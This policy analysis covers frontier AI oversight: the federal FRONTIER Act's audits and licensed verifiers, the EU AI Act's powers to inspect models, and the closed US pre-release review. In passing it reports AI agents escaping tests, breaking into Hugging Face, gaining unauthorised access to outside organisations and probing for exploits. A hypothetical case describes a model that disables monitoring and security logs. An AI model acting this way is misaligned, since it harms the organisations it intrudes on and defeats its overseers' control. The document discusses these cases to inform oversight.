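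### Two kinds of check in the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit similar to Illinois's. It would also require the largest companies to undergo continuing assessment by an *independent verification organisation*, a private body with a federal licence.

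| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
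| Main question | Did the company comply with section 10, including its own framework? | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who may do it | A competent party that the company hires | A competent party that the company hires | A licensed organisation that the company hires |

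The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Those requirements would make even the compliance audit more demanding than Illinois's, because a company could not pass by promising very little. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an earlier draft from June gave the licensing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body in the Commerce Department. Trahan argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the post would not be independent of the administration.

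A verifier has to judge whether, with a company's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than checking whether the company followed its procedures. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about both the benefit and the risk. The definition would also let a company run a large risk if the benefits looked large enough.

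If a verifier finds, for example, that a company's monitoring misses many of its internal agents, it sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will fix the problem, and the verifier then has a week to say whether the fix is adequate. By the thirtieth day, the company must file another report with the Under Secretary that includes the verifier's opinion. If the verifier later learns that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

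If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act gives any official a comparable power.

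The consequences are much weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. A company could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a filing or misrepresenting its response, but the bill sets no fine for leaving a known weakness unfixed. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when a company must make corrections.

The size thresholds would also exempt a laboratory that had raised and spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing from both kinds of check. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though lowering them would make more sense if dangerous models become cheaper to build. The bill's incident reporting rule is better than SB 53's because a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

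### OpenAI's support and the override of state laws

On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, it was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI is large enough to face the bill's strictest duties, so it was endorsing rules that would apply to itself as well as its competitors.

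It also stood to gain from the bill. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the ban as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. States could still enforce general laws, such as the ones California used to sue OpenAI, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal Act.

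Whether this is a good exchange depends partly on timing. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, and the federal compliance audits would start a year after enactment, so the two could begin at about the same time if the bill passed promptly. Federal verification would take longer, because the Under Secretary would first have to write rules and license someone to do it. If Congress overrode the state laws and the Commerce Department then ran late, companies could spend a year or two under less outside scrutiny than Illinois had planned.

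The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's September listing shows no action since. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

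### Too few auditors

Frontier AI auditing is not yet a profession. The organisations that do this work, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small, and together they would struggle to audit every large developer every year while continuing their own research. Illinois sensibly requires an auditor to have employed or contracted with experts in frontier-model safety, but the developers are competing for the same experts.

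The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one would start only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to take on a client, and would never start if no organisation qualified for a licence. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report each year on how many verifiers there were and whether they could meet demand.

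Other states have started to build a market for AI audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state should license auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they lay a "foundation". None of the three measures requires developers to hire an auditor, and being on California's register doesn't mean an auditor is good at the job.

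### No agreed standard

An Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few settled standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls assessment an open technical and policy challenge. It says that there is little agreement on which risks matter most and that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend.

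Illinois partly avoids this problem by having auditors check compliance. An auditor can check whether a promised test took place without knowing whether it was the right test. The federal bill would have verifiers judge adequacy, so the problem applies to it directly. Applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Methods could therefore improve without a new law, but a company could also choose the licensed verifier with the least demanding methods.

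*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four assurance levels, which measure confidence in the auditor's findings, not how safe the company is. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems at Level 1 to continuous verification at Level 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a general starting point and want Level 2 to be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A scale like this would help readers because two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. One auditor might conclude that a company's monitoring works after two weeks of reading its manuals, while another might reach that conclusion with live access to the logs and a way to check independently whether anyone had altered them. Illinois and the federal bill both require auditors to describe their methods, but neither sets a minimum level of assurance. An Illinois audit that consisted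 mostly of reading documents would provide little evidence about how the company's models behave.

### When the audited company pays

Under both Illinois's audit requirement and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Both forbid payment that depends on the result. For the yearly audits, they also forbid the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Federal verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. These rules don't remove the most common pressure on auditors, which is wanting to be hired again the next year.

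The best evidence on this pressure comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat already required certain plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

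They assigned about half of the plants at random to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors. Each plant was assigned an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Separate technicians checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

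Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

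This is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can ruin the audit. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. A legislature that copied only the payment rule might see much less improvement.

A second technician can check whether the first one lied about a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for the adequacy of an AI company's safeguards, so a lenient auditor could defend almost any conclusion as professional judgement. There are also only a handful of frontier developers and not many more auditors, which leaves little room for random assignment. Frontier auditors also need scarce skills and some familiarity with the company's systems, whereas the Gujarat auditors took routine measurements.

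The Gujarat experiment applies best to factual questions, such as whether the company ran the test it promised, whether the monitoring system was switched on in March, and whether the published score matches the internal record. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of these answers fairly cheaply. The Illinois audit contains many such questions, so Illinois could adopt most of the Gujarat reforms. The state agency could choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, who already have to pay fees under the Act. The federal bill comes closer to the Gujarat reforms on checking, since the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but it lets the company choose the verifier.

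METR avoids the problem by relying on donations, which works for a few assessments a year. Donors seem less likely to keep paying indefinitely for compulsory audits of some of the richest companies in the world.

### Who is liable for a bad audit

An auditor that wrongly clears a dangerous model could face claims far larger than it could pay, especially since many current evaluators are small nonprofits. Insurers have little history from which to price this risk, and good organisations may decline the work.

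The federal bill would make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The immunity would not cover firms that do only the yearly compliance audits, and the engrossed Illinois bill gave auditors no immunity.

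Such broad protection would remove one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts, as proof that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the equivalent threat would be the loss of a verifier's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the company ignored.

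That exception could lead verifiers to write defensive reports. A verifier worried about its licence has a reason to list every weakness it can imagine, and a company that receives 200 recommendations may have trouble telling which are urgent. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to that cap, would keep some financial pressure on verifiers without threatening to bankrupt them over one mistake.

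### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Agreeing on what outside evaluators can publish has already proved hard in the companies' voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

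The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would make it harder for other staff to speak frankly. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Such restrictions are fairly common in other professions, but this one would worsen the shortage of auditors and prevent the comparisons between companies that outsiders most lack.

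Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Two days after the story appeared, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, which gave Anthropic no veto over the risk analysis. Reuters says the talks had already been moving quickly, so the timing does not show that publicity changed the terms.

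A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. This overlap also led to Anthropic's redactions of METR's October assessment. Better relations between the two sides would not remove it, so someone has to decide whether confidentiality or risk assessment takes priority, and under the voluntary arrangements that is usually the company.

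A compulsory audit still leaves the company to decide what to redact unless the law gives that decision to somebody else. Illinois leaves it with the company. The federal bill is better, though its rules for compliance audits are not entirely clear. One clause gives officials only the redacted report, while another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The bill is clearer about verifiers' reports. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can see the full text, and either of them or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the bill permits the redaction.

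How much of an assessment became public would depend largely on how the Under Secretary read the permitted reasons for redaction. Besides trade secrets and security, a company could redact information to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are the main subject of a verifier's report. This exception has a purpose, because publishing the exact rules of a monitoring system could help an agent or a criminal evade it. But a broad reading would let a company redact most of the assessment and publish little more than the summary.

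## The European Union's power to inspect models

A company can set the terms when it lets METR or Apollo Research into its offices, but the European Union's AI Act gives a regulator that power for models sold in Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a model, including its weights, and fine a company that refuses. It has held these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest, a written request for information.

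### Duties on general-purpose models

The Act is best known for its rules on AI systems in fields such as hiring and medicine, but it has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

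Further duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so it can respond to training methods that need less computation without waiting for a new law.

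Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties also apply to open-source models.

These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which matters little for frontier models because companies replace them quickly. Legislators have since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The inspection power seems unchanged, because the European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes.

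### What companies send the AI Office

The Act states the safety duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in another way. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and none of the major Chinese developers was on the list.

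| What a signatory sends | When |
|---|---|
| Its safety framework | Within five business days of adopting or updating it |
| A report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith |
| A first report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |

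For each relevant test, the model report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, whereas officials in Illinois will receive an audit report that the company has already redacted. But the European report can arrive on the day of release, or three weeks later, so the AI Office may have no time to object before people start using the model.

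Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

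The first exception is reasonable for a minor update, but the company makes the comparison itself, using tests that a model may recognise. The second could become a common excuse because there are few qualified evaluators. In either case the company has to justify the omission in its model report, so the AI Office will at least know about it.

### The enforcement powers

Four articles of the Act contain the main powers.

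| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information under Article 91 was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
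| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Article 92 mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, goes much further. The Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while using it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Training data is not on the list, but employee-level access could well include it.

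The regulation also includes rules to stop a company from obstructing an evaluation while formally complying. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, and the company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret.

Before appointing an independent expert, the Commission checks for shared ownership, staff or resources with the company, and for contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Disqualifying everyone with such ties would make experts hard to find, because the people with the most experience of frontier models have usually gained it through agreements with the companies.

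These articles let the Commission demand information and access to a model, but they do not let it search an office or question an engineer under oath, both of which an American air-accident investigator can do. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which may partly make up for these gaps.

### One request from first letter to fine

Suppose Northgate, an imaginary American developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, sells a model in Europe. In March a newspaper reports that the model's agents have been switching off their customers' security logs. Northgate had described the risk of losing control of the model as acceptable in its model report.

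The AI Office may begin with a *structured dialogue*, a formal conversation about the company's tests and safeguards. It then sends a request under Article 91 that states the purpose, legal basis, deadline and possible fines. Northgate sends summaries of its tests but leaves out the runs that went badly. It could already be fined for this, because the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for failing to answer.

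The AI Office now has grounds to call the documents insufficient. It consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission adopts a decision requiring Northgate to provide the weights and employee-level access within three weeks. Northgate offers a slow connection that allows a few hundred queries a day. The Commission rejects the offer because the limit impedes the evaluation, and Northgate complies. With the logs off, the evaluators find that the model disables monitoring in about one in 50 long tasks.

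Under Article 93 the Commission asks Northgate to fix the fault. Northgate could end the matter by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. If Northgate refuses, the Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. Northgate has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, but its own staff cannot.

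The fine could reach €600 million. Northgate can challenge it at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Enforcement could take years. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step it takes restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. A company might argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a procedural regulation, because the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures.

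### The first four months

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which he thinks understated their importance. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

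Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the Commission's information requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

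In September, the Commission took a harsher tone with AI providers as reports of agents escaping from tests accumulated. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

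In October, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first targets to be named, in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, says the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the questions closely matches the August letters, so these may be the same requests. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office could move on to an evaluation.

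No evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine had become public by early December. No company is publicly known to have refused a formal demand for access, but the Commission may never have made one, so this is little evidence of how companies would respond.

The closest thing to a refusal came before the Commission had these powers, when it spent months negotiating for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the model only to a limited number of approved users. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access in September (The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks lasted five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic granted this access by agreement,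 and to a different agency, so it is little evidence of whether Article 92 works.

### The incident that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, although SB 53 probably did not require it to tell California. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law made the break-in reportable but may not cover future incidents. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt, which is a clear improvement on California's definition.

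But the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online repository of software packages, during another escape from testing. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported an episode in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

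*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the RubyGems report as one that the Act required. Euractiv is more cautious and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The Commission could settle the question by publishing a clear threshold or issuing a fine. Until it does, companies have good reason to choose the narrow reading.

### Models that are not on the European market

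Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. The text gives this reading considerable support, since it defines a model's provider partly as someone who places the model on the market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI had not meant its test to reach the real world.

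The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that the company later sells, since the AI Office can then ask how the company handled risks during training. A model that stays in internal use permanently is much harder, because the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggest that a model used for purely internal processes does not count as placed on the market unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Recalling a model that no customer has would also achieve little.

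GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, which gives the AI Office stronger grounds to investigate the incident if OpenAI offered that model in Europe. The office can also ask about OpenAI's general security and monitoring, because the same staff and systems cover the models the company sells there. These routes might produce most of the information the AI Office wants, but they would not work against a company that kept all its best models out of Europe.

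Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that a provider facing a market restriction can say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He wants regulators to specify measures that would prevent the next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes the fault.

### Staff and foreign governments

The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's team needed weeks to study one question at Anthropic, even with the company's help. A unit of 36 could probably manage a few such investigations at once but could not follow every frontier model sold in Europe. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can hire outside experts. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's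 negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office still needs political backing, resources and technical expertise.

Most of the companies the EU supervises under the AI Act are based outside the EU. The Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU, and fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a company with many European customers has good reason to cooperate. A company with few European customers or assets has much less to lose by ignoring a fine or leaving the market.

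Export bans may also prevent a company from cooperating. In June 2026 a US export order cut off ENISA's access to Mythos, while some private testers, including Cisco, kept their access to an early version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). If the Commission demanded a model's weights while a similar order was in force, the developer would have to break either EU or US law. The Commission could still fine the developer, but would find it hard to argue that obeying an export ban was wilful obstruction. It might avoid this conflict by testing the model on the company's premises in the United States, if the US government allowed it.

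### What the public can read

EU rules let the regulator, rather than the company, decide much of what stays secret. When the Commission gathers documents for a possible fine, it can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as public. It can also disclose a business secret when there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object. Evaluators working under voluntary agreements do not have this power.

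The July regulation does not require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. Ordinary filings do not become public either. Signatories to the Code are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, but Euractiv reports that many have supplied very little or nothing.

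Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company's model report is any good, or whether any of those 36 people has read it. Researchers found the RubyGems incident, and outsiders learned that OpenAI had filed no report on it when the Commission answered a journalist's question.

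## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

US officials review frontier models before release, but the White House has not published the rules for the review. The European Commission has published its rules for inspecting models, though it may never publish what it finds. The US review comes from an executive order, signed by President Trump in June 2026, that describes the arrangement as voluntary. Within a month, however, officials had caused Anthropic to shut down two models and asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of its next ones.

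### What the executive order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It creates a category called *covered frontier models* for models whose ability to attack computer systems passes a threshold that the government sets. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Under the order, the tests used to make that decision are classified.

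The order offers developers three options. They may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They may also help the government choose those partners, which get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this first limited release, although news reports often say they come before public release.

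A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The signed order rejects that model, stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute.

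The disclaimer applies only to its own section of the order. The order gave officials no new power to block a model, but another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The shutdown and the staged release

The Commerce Department used that power ten days later. The fullest dated account is Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing the administration. According to the filing, the department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model.

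The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* says the directive barred Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, or to anyone outside the United States. The paper relies partly on a reportedly leaked copy of the directive. Anthropic could hardly check every customer's nationality in 90 minutes, and it responded by withdrawing both models from all users, including Americans.

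Officials acted after learning that users could *jailbreak* the models, or get around the safeguards that limited their use for hacking. They also worried that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. Commerce restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

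Before the shutdown had ended, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a limited group that the government had vetted. It also said it did not want such vetting to become the permanent norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restricted stage lasted two weeks.

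The two cases differ in how far the government can be held accountable. Commerce acted against Anthropic under export-control law, so a court could at least consider whether the law allowed the action. OpenAI complied with a request, which left nothing obvious to challenge, but refusing would have been risky when the same administration had just shut down a competitor's models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had in effect created an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

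The evidence does not quite support that. Both interventions came before the government had finished the framework, and the shutdown relied on a different law, so neither shows how the finished review works. They do show companies what may happen to a model that worries officials.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Until the order, the main federal tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its new name and purpose in June 2025. It made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing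 as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the new framework and gives NIST only a consulting role. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the Center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the administration put the order into effect.

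Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter released on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let the Center publish as much as possible. He argued that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had exposed security flaws and helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

On 23 July the Center and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model. The pause in publishing may have ended by then, or it may have covered only American companies' models. If it covered only those, the public can read the government's tests of foreign models but not its results for the models most Americans use.

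Public reporting on American models had never been guaranteed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

The Center still has a role outside the secret review. In October, through a partnership with the Center, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses a slightly different acronym for the Center, which suggests its name has changed again.

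### What outsiders know about the framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August. After that meeting, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details.

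Nearly everything outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

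Another reported term would limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff. If so, the company might have to stop much of its internal use of the model for up to 30 days. That would be a safeguard, but it would also give companies a reason to submit models late. The published accounts do not make clear whether the limit covers all internal use or only the copy under review.

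The framework leaves out open-weight models. Chinese ones are presumably excluded because the government can't make a Chinese company submit a model, and the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

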